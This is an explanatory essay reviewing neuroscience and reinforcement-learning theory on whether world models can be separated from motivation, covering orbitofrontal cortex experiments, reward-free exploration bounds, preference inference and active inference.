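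They suggest two ways to separate reward from licking. Experimenters could activate the dopamine system directly, which would deliver something like a reward without giving the mouse anything to lick. Or they could compare the same licks before and after the mouse has drunk enough to stop wanting water. Until somebody runs one of these tests across the whole brain, the map is poor evidence that most of the cortex responds to how good an outcome is.

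Even a genuine response to reward wouldn't show that a region stores values, because value is what an animal expects before the outcome arrives. After the first responses, many regions reacted at roughly the same time, which Meshulam and colleagues take as a hint of a common signal broadcast across the brain. Responses were especially strong in the thalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. All this would fit Hawkins's expectation that the old brain signals to the cortex when something good has happened.

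The choice signals fit his view less well. Before the mouse moved, neurons in the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum all carried information about which way it would turn, and some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain and hindbrain. If the cortex worked out the options and lower regions only supplied the motivation, one would expect these signals to be divided more neatly between regions.

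### Changing what a monkey prefers

To find out whether monkeys use the OFC's value signals, experimenters have altered the signals during a choice. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports experiments that passed electric currents into the OFC of rhesus monkeys. Low currents increased the subjective value of individual offers and biased the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction. High currents disrupted both the valuation and comparison of offers, which made choices more variable.

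The prediction relies on how offer value cells encode value. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, their firing rises linearly with value, with a slope that depends on the range of values available at the time. Suppose a cell's firing goes from 0 to 20 pulses a second over whatever range is on offer, and the current adds 2 pulses a second. The extra pulses are equivalent to 0.2 units of value for a juice that varies between 0 and 2 units, and to 1 unit for a juice that varies between 0 and 10. The current should therefore bias choices toward the juice with the wider range. Ballesta and colleagues report that the bias did depend on range, which would be unlikely if the current had only distracted the monkeys.

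For their own experiment, Ballesta and colleagues used much weaker currents, 5 to 15 microamps instead of 25 to 125. They presented the two offers one after the other and stimulated the OFC during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. Stimulation during the second offer made the monkeys' choices less consistent but didn't change the relative value of the juices. Stimulation during the first offer didn't make choices less consistent. A monkey can compare the offers only after it has seen both, so this timing suggests the current interfered with the comparison.

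The monkeys didn't make more errors or respond more slowly, so they hadn't simply lost interest. They also didn't become more likely to repeat their last choice or favour one side. The experiment used only two animals, but the same effect appeared in both.

The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that the OFC is involved in processing values, since changing its activity changed how much the monkeys appeared to value a juice. They are weaker evidence that the OFC stores those values, because stimulating it would have the same effect if another region calculated the value of each juice and sent the result through the OFC.

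### Stopping the cortex from learning

A better test of storage is to prevent the connections in the OFC from changing. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice to choose between two water spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely to be filled on each trial, for example 60% against 10%, and these chances changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. The mice did best if they favoured the spout that had recently given water more often.

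Within a session, the mice had to keep track of which spout was currently better. Over many sessions, they had to learn that keeping track was a good strategy, and how much weight to give recent rewards. Hattori and colleagues suspected that the slow learning across sessions happens through changes in the OFC's connections, and that the fast learning within a session then needs only the OFC's ongoing activity.

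They had seen the same arrangement in artificial neural networks. They trained five networks on a similar task, updating the connections only at the end of each session. The trained networks still adjusted their choices from trial to trial within a session, because their circulating activity carried a record of recent choices and rewards.

To test this in mice, Hattori and colleagues gave OFC neurons a light-activated protein that blocks an enzyme neurons use to strengthen their connections. In each of 30 sessions, they switched on the light for three seconds after every choice. The five treated mice were slower than five control mice to learn to use recent rewards. The same treatment had no detectable effect on five mice that were already experts.

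Silencing the OFC had the opposite pattern of effects. In expert mice, Hattori and colleagues silenced it on about 13% of trials, and on those trials recent rewards largely stopped influencing the choice. The mice followed whatever bias they had towards one side rather than choosing at random, and largely recovered on the next trial.

This experiment shows that reward changes the OFC's own connections in a way that helps mice choose. Recordings from the same neurons over weeks fit this, since some value signals became stronger as the mice improved. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the cortex stores only a map. But the experiment had only five mice in each group, and learning was delayed rather than abolished, so it can't show that the OFC is the only place where mice learn to value things.

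It is easier to reconcile with a cortex that depends on a teaching signal. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that evaluates how well the actor is doing. Hattori and colleagues conclude that the OFC serves at least as the actor. They suggest that the critic may be in other prefrontal areas, the striatum or the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons.

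### Choosing without the OFC

If the OFC stores values, animals should have trouble choosing without it, but whether they do depends on the kind of choice. In the devaluation experiments that Barack reviews, monkeys first learn which objects go with which foods. The experimenters then feed them as much as they want of their favorite food and let them choose between the objects. Healthy monkeys usually choose the object that leads to the other food, while monkeys with damage to the central part of the OFC usually keep choosing the food they have just had their fill of.

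These monkeys had no trouble learning about the objects, but the damage seems to have left them unable to update an old preference. They resemble the maze robot that stores a 10 next to "turn left" and keeps turning left after someone has fed it.

In another experiment that Barack describes, Murray and colleagues temporarily inactivated the back or front part of the central OFC, either before monkeys ate their fill or afterwards. Inactivating the back part impaired the monkeys' later choices only when done before the meal, while inactivating the front part impaired them only when done afterwards. The back part may therefore be needed to register that a food has become less attractive, and the front part to use this information in a choice.

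Ordinary choices between familiar foods can survive without the OFC. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) adapted the juice task for rats, using touchscreens and food pellets of different flavours. They silenced the medial OFC of six rats while the rats considered the offers. The ratio at which the rats were indifferent moved by 0.3%, and the test could have detected a change of about 10%. The consistency of the rats' choices didn't change either.

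The silencing disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on this area, so it did work. The team had already silenced the lateral OFC, which also left the rats' choices unchanged but disrupted their response to devaluation. Gardner and colleagues conclude that several overlapping circuits can each support this sort of choice.

Five years later, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) got a different result in rats. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, they had rats choose between blackcurrant and lemon water in different amounts. When they silenced the ventrolateral OFC of 12 rats, the rats chose the larger reward less often. Each rat normally had a mild preference for one flavour, which stayed stable for four months in some rats, but their preferences with the OFC silenced were unrelated to their usual ones.

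The two teams silenced somewhat different parts of the OFC, using different methods and tasks, and nobody has established which difference matters. Gore and colleagues also ran a control task in which the rats had no choice to make, and with the OFC silenced, they still responded faster to signs of a larger reward. So even where the OFC is necessary for choosing, some knowledge of a reward's value must be available outside it.

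The null results weaken the claim that the OFC is *the* place where brains store values, but they don't show that Hawkins's account is right. Animals without a working OFC still fail the devaluation test, which depends most on combining what an animal knows with what it currently wants.

### Values, maps or neither

Neuroscientists disagree about what the OFC represents, and part of the disagreement bears on whether the cortex is a map. Barack describes two main theories. According to *value theory*, the OFC represents how much each option in a decision is worth. According to *task state theory*, which appeared in the early 2010s, it represents the structure of the situation, meaning which state the animal is in and where each action could lead.

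Barack illustrates the second theory with someone deciding whether to cross a street. Crossing leads to the opposite pavement with probability 0.6 and to hospital with probability 0.4, while waiting leaves the person where they started. Like the maze robot's table, this is a world model, and task state theorists borrow Tolman's term "cognitive map".

Each theory explains some results that the other has trouble explaining. OFC neurons respond to which rule is in force in a task, and a rule is a fact about the situation rather than the value of an option. Animals with OFC damage are also as good as healthy ones at learning which objects bring rewards, which is odd if the OFC represents value. However, monkeys with extensive OFC damage did as well as healthy ones in a task where they had to keep track of two strategies without any cue for which one applied. They should have done worse if the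 OFC held the map of the task.

Task state theory makes the OFC a map, which Hawkins might welcome, but the map includes value. Barack explains that the theory's supporters treat value as one component of a task state.

In *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, Elston and Wallis (2025) had two monkeys choose between pictures whose value depended on whether state A or state B applied. A cue at the start of each trial indicated the state. Neurons in the hippocampus represented the state when the cue appeared, and neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) represented it later, when the monkey had to choose. The firing of many OFC neurons varied with value in one state but not in the other.

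Elston and Wallis also compared the overall pattern of activity that represented value in each state. The angle between the patterns would be 0 degrees if both states used the same code and 90 degrees if the codes were unrelated. It averaged 34 degrees in the hippocampus and 77 in the OFC. They think the hippocampus signals to the OFC which state applies, and that this signal selects the appropriate set of values. A neuron that signals value only in state A carries information about both a fact and a value, so it would be difficult to remove one and leave the other.

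Other researchers doubt that OFC neurons usually represent the overall value of an option. In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) recorded from 322 OFC neurons while two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of getting them. Separate bars on the screen represented sweetness and probability, so the researchers could tell which attribute a monkey was looking at.

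At any one time, the firing of only about 10% of these neurons depended on both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen option, as it should if they represented the option's overall value. Between 20% and 30% followed a single attribute. Shortly after a monkey looked at one drink's sweetness bar, neurons tended to fire more if that drink was sweet and less if the other drink was sweet. The monkeys seemed to compare the drinks on one attribute at a time, and the attribute changed as their eyes moved.

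This result could slightly support the view that world modeling can be separated from motivation, because sweetness and probability are facts about the world. A neuron that fires more for a sweeter drink might be registering sugar rather than desire. Perkins and Rich showed that the neurons weren't just responding to tall bars, since in some colours a taller bar meant a worse drink. But both monkeys liked sweeter drinks throughout, so the experiment couldn't distinguish how sweet a drink was from how much they wanted it. Repeating the experiment with monkeys that had just drunk a lot of sugar water would be a way to tell the two apart.

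Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv take the most sceptical position, arguing in a 2021 paper that the brain may not represent economic value anywhere, at least not as a quantity on a common scale that it uses by default to make choices. Neural activity can rise and fall with value without representing it, and an animal could choose by following simple rules, or by learning directly which action to take in each situation. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, had already raised a related concern, that researchers have found value-related signals in so many places, including the primary visual cortex, that finding another one explains little. Some of these signals may only direct attention towards things that matter to the animal.

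Hayden and Niv's argument is a good reason not to assume that neurons encode value whenever their firing correlates with it. The argument is harder to reconcile with the stimulation experiments, in which extra firing changed the monkeys' choices as extra value would. Even if Hayden and Niv are right, motivation is still present in the cortex. If the cortex stores learned rules such as "turn left here", it contains preferences in a form that is harder to separate from knowledge than a list of values would be.

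### Where the wanting starts

Byrnes separates world modeling from motivation more precisely than Hawkins does, and his version is consistent with more of this evidence. He thinks the cortex and striatum both belong to the part of the brain that learns, but store different things. If someone wants to get out of debt, connections in the cortex store what "getting out of debt" means, and connections in the striatum store that the person wants it. The reward that trained those striatal connections comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

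The division between cortex and striatum has mixed support. Stott and Redish describe two experiments, one in rats and one in monkeys, in which value-related signals appeared in the ventral striatum before they appeared in the OFC or a neighbouring region, as one would expect if the striatum scored each option and the cortex received the result afterwards.

Gore and colleagues found the reverse order in a different part of the striatum. When their rats chose the larger reward, information about which side they would choose appeared in the OFC about 24 milliseconds before it appeared in the dorsomedial striatum. When the rats chose the smaller reward, it appeared in the striatum first, by about 45 milliseconds. The two sets of results concern different signals and regions, so they don't contradict each other, but neither order is a general rule.

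Silencing the dorsomedial striatum is a more direct test. It made rats worse at choosing the larger reward, as silencing the OFC did, but it left their preference for blackcurrant or lemon intact. If the striatum stores how much a rat wants blackcurrant, silencing it should have disrupted the preference. Byrnes could answer that the preference is in a part of the striatum that Gore and colleagues didn't silence, or that silencing the OFC disrupted the preference because the striatum no longer received the information that the drink was blackcurrant. Both answers are possible, but Gore and colleagues also found that OFC neurons responded more strongly to what a reward was worth to the rat than to its size, and that neurons in the dorsomedial striatum didn't. Together with Hattori's experiment, this makes it likely that at least some learned wanting is in the cortex.

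The other half of Byrnes's view, that the reward behind these values comes from outside the cortex, holds up much better. The cortex could store values and calculate with them without being their source, just as a shop's till stores and adds up prices that were set elsewhere. Most experiments in this area test whether the OFC stores or calculates values. They don't test where the values come from, because the animals work for juice, water or food, which they already wanted before the experiment began.

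In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 artificial neural networks on choices like those in the juice task. The experimenters set the value of each good and rewarded the networks accordingly. The networks began with random connections and learned the relative values from reward alone. They also developed units that behaved like the monkeys' offer value and chosen value cells, and others that signalled which good the network would choose.

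Battista and colleagues then found the preferences in the strengths of the connections that brought information about the offers into the network. When they removed the connections among the network's own units, the network could no longer choose, but it still carried information about value. So a network can have OFC-like neurons, store its preferences and use them to compare options, even though all of those preferences came from a reward that someone else designed. Finding the same kinds of cells in a monkey is therefore not evidence that its cortex generates its own wants.

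To show that, researchers would need to find an innate drive in the cortex, and none of these experiments looked for one. OFC responses fall after a monkey drinks its fill, but this doesn't demonstrate such a drive, because the satiety signal could reach the cortex from subcortical regions.

The simulation also points to a difficulty for Hawkins's plan to copy the cortex and leave out the drives. Once a network like this has learned, its preferences are in its connections, and disconnecting the source of reward wouldn't remove them. Copying a cortex that had already learned from rewards would therefore copy its preferences too. An engineer would avoid this problem by copying only the design of the cortex and never giving the copy a reward.

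## Mathematical results on models, rewards and behaviour

An engineer who copied the design of the cortex but gave the copy no reward would still need it to learn a good model. Studying animals can't show whether that is possible, because every animal has drives. Theorists, however, can define a learner without drives and prove what it can learn. They have also proved results about the reverse problem of inferring what a system knows or wants from its behaviour.

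### Learning the map before knowing the reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, split learning into two phases. In the first, an agent explores an unknown world without receiving any reward, recording where it was, what it did and where it ended up. In the second, it can no longer explore and must work out a good policy for a given reward function from its records alone. This is much like Blodgett's experiment with unfed rats, except that the person choosing the reward may pick the one the agent is worst prepared for, as many times as they like.

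The world has S states and A actions, an episode lasts H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The agent succeeds if its policy earns within ε of the best possible total. Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm succeeds for every reward function at once, with probability at least 1 − p, after a number of episodes no larger than:

c · [H⁵S²Aι / ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³ / ε]

Here c is a fixed constant and ι is the logarithm of SAH/(pε), which grows slowly. When ε is small, the first term dominates. Doubling the number of states then roughly quadruples the bound, and doubling the episode length multiplies it by about 32. Ten times the precision requires about a hundred times as many episodes.

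The bound covers the worst case, so it can be far too high for an easy world. For a two-step version of the T-maze with four states, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the first term alone is more than 100,000 episodes, even with c and ι set to 1. Yet nothing in that maze is random, and a robot could learn it in a few moves. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of episodes needed grows.

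Most of the difficulty is in reaching each state. Suppose a corridor has 20 junctions with two options each, and any wrong turn sends the robot back to the start. A robot that chooses at random will reach the end about once in a million attempts. Jin and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by taking each state in turn and giving an artificial reward of 1 for being there at a given step and 0 for everything else. An existing reinforcement learning method then learns how to get there. Once the agent has policies for reaching every state, it picks among them at random and records what happens. The model is a set of counts. If the robot turned left 200 times and reached the food on 140 of them, the estimated probability that turning left leads to the food is 0.7.

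The proof depends on ignoring states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the policy most likely to reach a state does so with a probability below ε/(2SH²), that state can't contribute enough reward to matter. With 100 states, 10 steps and an ε of 0.1, the threshold is five in a million. For the other states, the agent gathers enough data to estimate the value of any policy under any reward, so a plan that looks good in the model is also good in the world. Ignoring the rare states is safe only because no reward can exceed 1. If one very rare event mattered a million times more to a learner than anything else, the learner would have to model that event too.

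An agent that doesn't know its reward in advance needs a number of episodes that grows with S², where S is the number of states, while an agent that does know it needs a number that grows only with S. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm with their guarantee can avoid the extra factor of S. In a world with 1,000 states, that could mean exploring 1,000 times as much.

But much of this extra data is needed only because the learner must prepare for every possible reward function. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related result for a learner preparing for only N reward functions, where the data needed grows with S times the logarithm of N. There are 2^S ways to mark each state as good or bad, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to S, so preparing for all of them would bring back the extra factor of S. A learner with only a few possible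 drives would need very little extra data.

Jin and colleagues' theorem is the strongest formal support for separate learning, but it applies only to worlds small enough for every state to have its own entry in a table. A robot with a camera would need an entry for every possible image. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) replaces the table with a list of features. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for these linear worlds that grows with the cube of the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. The title of *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) states that learning without a reward has no disadvantage in linear worlds. However, somebody has to supply features that describe the world well, and finding those is a large part of what a brain has to do.

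"Reward-free" also needs a qualification, because Jin and colleagues' agent does pursue rewards while it explores, but the algorithm generates them itself. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* describes another algorithm, which uses a bonus based on 1/n for an action the agent has already tried n times in a given state, so the bonus shrinks with repetition. These algorithms fit Byrnes's expectation that a general learner needs some form of curiosity.

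However, the artificial rewards don't appear in the records the agent plans from, and they are unrelated to food or water. So the theorem supports separate learning in a slightly weaker form than Hawkins might want. Something has to make the learner explore, but it can be unrelated to any goal the learner is later given.

### When the map is too small for the world

Jin and colleagues' agent can store every transition it sees, but brains and neural networks have to leave things out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that what a model leaves out should depend on what it is needed for. They call two models *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if the Bellman equation gives the same results with either model, even if the models differ in every other way.

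In a variation on the maze, each arm ends in a place that may have food, under a lamp that is either red or green. The left arm has food 90% of the time and a red lamp 10% of the time. The right arm has food 10% of the time and a red lamp 90% of the time. The food and the lamp vary independently. Suppose a robot's model can represent only one of these two probabilities for each arm and must treat the other as 50%. Food gives a reward of 10, and the lamp's colour doesn't affect the reward.

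| Model | Food on left | Food on right | Red on left | Red on right | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True world | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Food model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 9 | 1 |
| Lamp model | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 5 | 5 |

The two small models are equally accurate overall. The food model is right 90% of the time about the food and 50% of the time about the lamp, and the reverse is true of the lamp model. A training method that rewards only accurate prediction would therefore score them equally, but a robot looking for food could use only the food model to decide where to go. If the robot were seeking red light instead, it would need the lamp model.

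Grimm and colleagues give a stronger example, where the best-fitting model leads to the wrong choice. An agent gets a reward whenever it enters state 1. From there, action a leads back to state 1 with probability 0.6 and to state 2 with probability 0.4. Action b leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so a is better.

The model, however, can only represent actions that lead to states 1 and 3 with equal probability. It can describe b perfectly. For a, the best fit gives states 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes a look worse than b. Training the model to get the values right instead produces 0.5, 0 and 0.5. An agent that plans with this model chooses correctly, even though the description of a is very inaccurate: it rules out state 2, where a leads 40% of the time, and includes state 3, where a never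 leads.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers collected data by taking random actions in three simple environments, including a ball-catching game and a cart balancing a pole, and then limited how much the models could represent. Models trained for value generally led to better policies than models trained for accurate prediction, especially under tighter limits. Since both kinds of model learned from random behaviour, the difference came from what information the models kept, not from one learner visiting more useful places.

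This weakens the case for learning a model without regard to value, but only for a learner with limited capacity and few goals. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding value functions narrows the set of acceptable models until only the true one is left. With 100 states and 4 actions, a full transition table has 40,000 entries. If the model has to work for every action, each additional value function that isn't a combination of the earlier ones removes up to 400 degrees of freedom, and 100 such functions remove them all. A robot that might be given any goal therefore needs the full model, which Jin and colleagues' agent also tries to learn.

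*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, notes that classical methods may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. But irrelevant aspects can become relevant overnight, as they did for Robinson and Berridge's salt-hungry rats. The rats had learned which lever meant salt before they had any use for it, so at least some animals leave out less than the food model does.

Still, any learner with limited space has some reason to let its values influence its world model. Grimm and colleagues think this helps explain the success of several AI systems, including MuZero, whose model learns to predict values. If the cortex saves space in the same way, its model will reflect what the animal cares about, even if the rewards themselves come from elsewhere. This influence is not itself a goal, because if you set the food model's rewards to zero, it still has more detail about food than about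 lamps but no longer gives the robot any reason to turn left.

### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent that can achieve goals must have learned. They are responding to the idea, made famous by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world can serve as its own model.

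The agent's world has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal as input. A goal might be to reach the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher in the next step, or it might allow a choice between two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent may be imperfect, but for every goal up to a maximum depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

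Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the transition probabilities of its world. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P is 0.7 and the agent performs perfectly on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent is only guaranteed half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.092. The bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that often fails.

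The proof makes the agent choose between bets. Suppose a robot's wheels slip, so turning left takes it to the food only 70% of the time. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways, by turning left ten times with at most r successes or by turning left ten times with more than r. The robot must commit to one option with its first action, for instance by flashing a light for one or sounding a horn for the other.

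When r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a perfect robot sounds the horn. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it flashes the light. The observer can tell from this switch that the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without ever seeing the robot turn left. More turns would narrow the range. An imperfect robot might choose wrongly when the chances are nearly even, but not when one option is much more likely, so the observer can still locate the switching point, though less precisely.

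The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent needn't have learned the transition probabilities, and that nobody could recover them from its behaviour. An animal or machine could therefore act sensibly from moment to moment without a world model.

They also tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

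Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe. The proof also requires far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a related result, that agents which do well on average across a family of prediction tasks must have an internal state that tracks the distinctions those tasks depend on.

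These theorems prove that an agent competent enough at varied goals must have a world model. But a system can have a world model without having goals, as the maze robot with every reward set to zero shows. The theorems therefore don't contradict Hawkins, and they support his view that general intelligence requires a model of the world. They don't show that a system trained only to predict will stay free of goals, because they don't cover how a system acquires its model.

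These results are compatible with knowledge and goals being thoroughly mixed. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's policy encodes the model, and that they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. The knowledge could be spread across the same connections that select actions, with no separate model for an engineer to find. However, the method for recovering the model produces only transition probabilities, so in principle someone could extract a goal-free model from an agent that had learned everything it knew in pursuit of goals. This would avoid the problem of copying a trained cortex along with its preferences, at least in a world small enough for an observer to ask about every transition.

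The result is less reassuring about risk, because a very accurate world model makes it easy to add a goal, even if the model has none itself. Richens and colleagues point out that anyone with an accurate world model can use it to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the world.

### One action and two opposite rewards

Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's knowledge because they know its goal and assume that it is reasonably competent. An observer often doesn't know the goal and can't assume competence. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to infer what someone wants from what they do, and usually assume that the person acts more or less rationally.

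Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function, R, and a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the world perfectly and what the agent would do in every state, but has to guess both p and R.

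They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof is very short. For whatever policy the observer sees, there is a possible planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy, so the reward could be anything. Other explanations do make use of the reward but get it backwards. A robot that turns left, towards the food, fits all of these descriptions:

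| Planner | Reward for food | Reward for water | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 10 | 2 | Left |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −10 | −2 | Left |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | Left |

Watching the robot for longer wouldn't help, because the observer already knows everything it would do. Someone trying to help the robot could therefore make a serious mistake. If they believed the second row and were good at getting high rewards, they would keep the robot away from food.

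When theories fit the facts equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds only a few symbols, so "the robot loves food" and "the robot hates food but is terrible at avoiding it" are almost equally simple explanations. Explanations that build in the whole policy, such as "the robot always turns left", are also nearly as short as possible.

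They also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer than these. A reasonable account of a human would have to specify every bias, such as the tendency to offer more for something after seeing an irrelevant large number, and explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A good objection to the conjecture is that a complicated explanation of someone's behaviour can still be the shortest one available. If people do have drives and a planner that serves those drives, a program that generates their behaviour from these parts might be shorter than one that generates it another way. The argument also seems to prove too much, because physicists manage to separate laws from starting conditions even though one could equally explain the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a law that everything happens exactly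 as it did.

This reply makes the reward-ignoring planners less worrying, but it doesn't address reversed signs, which require almost nothing extra however the behaviour is produced. The problem also persists in practice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it among the inherent difficulties of learning rewards from demonstrations.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want or what counts as a mistake. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. For example, they might assume that someone who keeps finding new ways to get to food probably wants it.

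The theorem is about what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it doesn't show that knowledge and motivation are inseparable inside the agent. An engineer who opened up the maze robot would find separate tables for its map and its rewards, even though nobody could prove from its behaviour that they were there. Neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate the orbitofrontal cortex or silence part of the striatum, so their evidence isn't limited in the same way.

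Looking inside a system doesn't remove every ambiguity. An engineer could build one robot that stores 10 for food and picks the highest number, and another that stores −10 and picks the lowest. These robots differ only in their sign convention, so it would be unreasonable to say that the second hates food. But a robot that plans a route to food really is different from one that stores the instruction "left" for the junction, because they work differently inside and need different changes to send them elsewhere.

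The blocked-arm test can help detect that difference from outside. It can't prove that a robot has a goal, because a long enough list of stored responses could include the detour. But the list would need an entry for every obstacle anyone might think of, so each new detour the robot finds makes a goal a more likely explanation. The same applies to a system trained only to predict. To find out whether it has acquired a goal, researchers must either examine how it selects its outputs or put enough new obstacles in its way that a stored habit would fail.

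## Theories in which a goal is a kind of prediction

The maze robot kept its map and its rewards in separate tables. Some neuroscientists think brains don't separate the two, because a goal is itself a prediction that the body then acts to make true. This would be a serious problem for Hawkins, who holds that the cortex constantly makes predictions without wanting anything. If wanting is a form of predicting, a machine that copied the cortex's way of predicting might start wanting things too.

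### Acting to make a prediction come true

The best-developed theory of this kind is active inference. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which was also the idea behind the feedback in the DishBrain experiment. In this theory, the surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the organism's model gave it. An observation with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. Free energy is never smaller than surprise and is easier to calculate, so an organism can keep surprise low by keeping free energy low.

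If you expect your cup to be on the desk and it isn't, you can change your mind about where it is, or you can put it on the desk. Active inference explains all action as doing the second. It also represents an organism's preferences as prior expectations. An animal that needs warmth "expects" to be warm, so it finds cold surprising and moves until it is warm again.

To choose between actions, the organism compares their expected free energy (EFE) and takes the action with the lowest. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form:

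EFE(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

Here a is an action, o is what the organism might observe afterwards, and s is the hidden state of the world. P̃(o) is the probability of o under the organism's preferences. Both averages, E, are over the observations the organism forecasts for that action. The preference term is small when the action is likely to lead to preferred observations. The information term measures how much the organism expects its beliefs about the world to change once it sees the result. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) writes this term as mutual information, which makes it easy to calculate by hand.

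Suppose the robot is at the junction of its maze, and each arm either has food or is empty. It knows the left arm well, and finds food there 60% of the time. It has never tried the right arm, which could be a good one with food 90% of the time or a bad one with food 10% of the time. It considers these equally likely, so its forecast for the right arm is 50%. Going left would teach it nothing. Going right would give it 0.368 units of information about which kind of arm it is. The robot's choice then depends on how strongly its preferences favour food:

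| Probability of food under the preferences | Left: preference term | Left: EFE | Right: preference term | Right: EFE | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 | Right |
| 80% | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.548 | Right |
| 99% | 1.848 | 1.848 | 2.308 | 1.940 | Left |

In the top row, the robot has no preference for food and goes right only because it would learn something. In the middle row, it prefers food, but the information is still worth the slightly lower chance of getting it. Once the preferred probability passes about 97.5%, the robot goes left.

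The word "expect" has two meanings in this example. In the middle row, the robot "expects" food 80% of the time in the sense that it prefers this, but it forecasts food 60% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. It chooses by comparing the forecasts with the preference, so it needs both. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) points out that the usual notation makes preferences look like part of the organism's model of the world, although they generally differ from what the model predicts and stay fixed during learning. The formula therefore still contains a model of the world and a separate set of preferences.

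Wei shows that one can rewrite the preferences as rewards by setting the reward for an observation equal to the logarithm of its preferred probability. The hungry robot in the original maze, which got 10 for food and 2 for water, becomes a robot that "expects" food 99.97% of the time. Active inference then looks like reinforcement learning with a bonus for gaining information. Wei finds that the bonus partly makes up for a weakness in the formula, which evaluates plans as if the agent couldn't update its beliefs about the world while carrying them out. An ideal reward-seeker takes future learning into account, so it explores without a bonus whenever exploring would lead to more reward. The bonus can also distract an agent from its task.

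Active inference does make it harder to learn a world model separately from preferences. According to *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, the agent's model has to be biased towards favourable observations, and the agent explores mostly where it also expects to get what it prefers. The resulting model suits the agent's preferences but may not be accurate about everything else, which is the same bias as in the hungry rat's log.

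### Moving an arm by predicting where it will be

The theory's most concrete proposal is an account of movement by Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012). In *Predictions not commands*, they argue that the motor cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the sensations the limb will produce, and the spinal cord then moves the limb so that the prediction comes true. In the conventional account, the motor cortex determines which muscles should contract and sends them commands.

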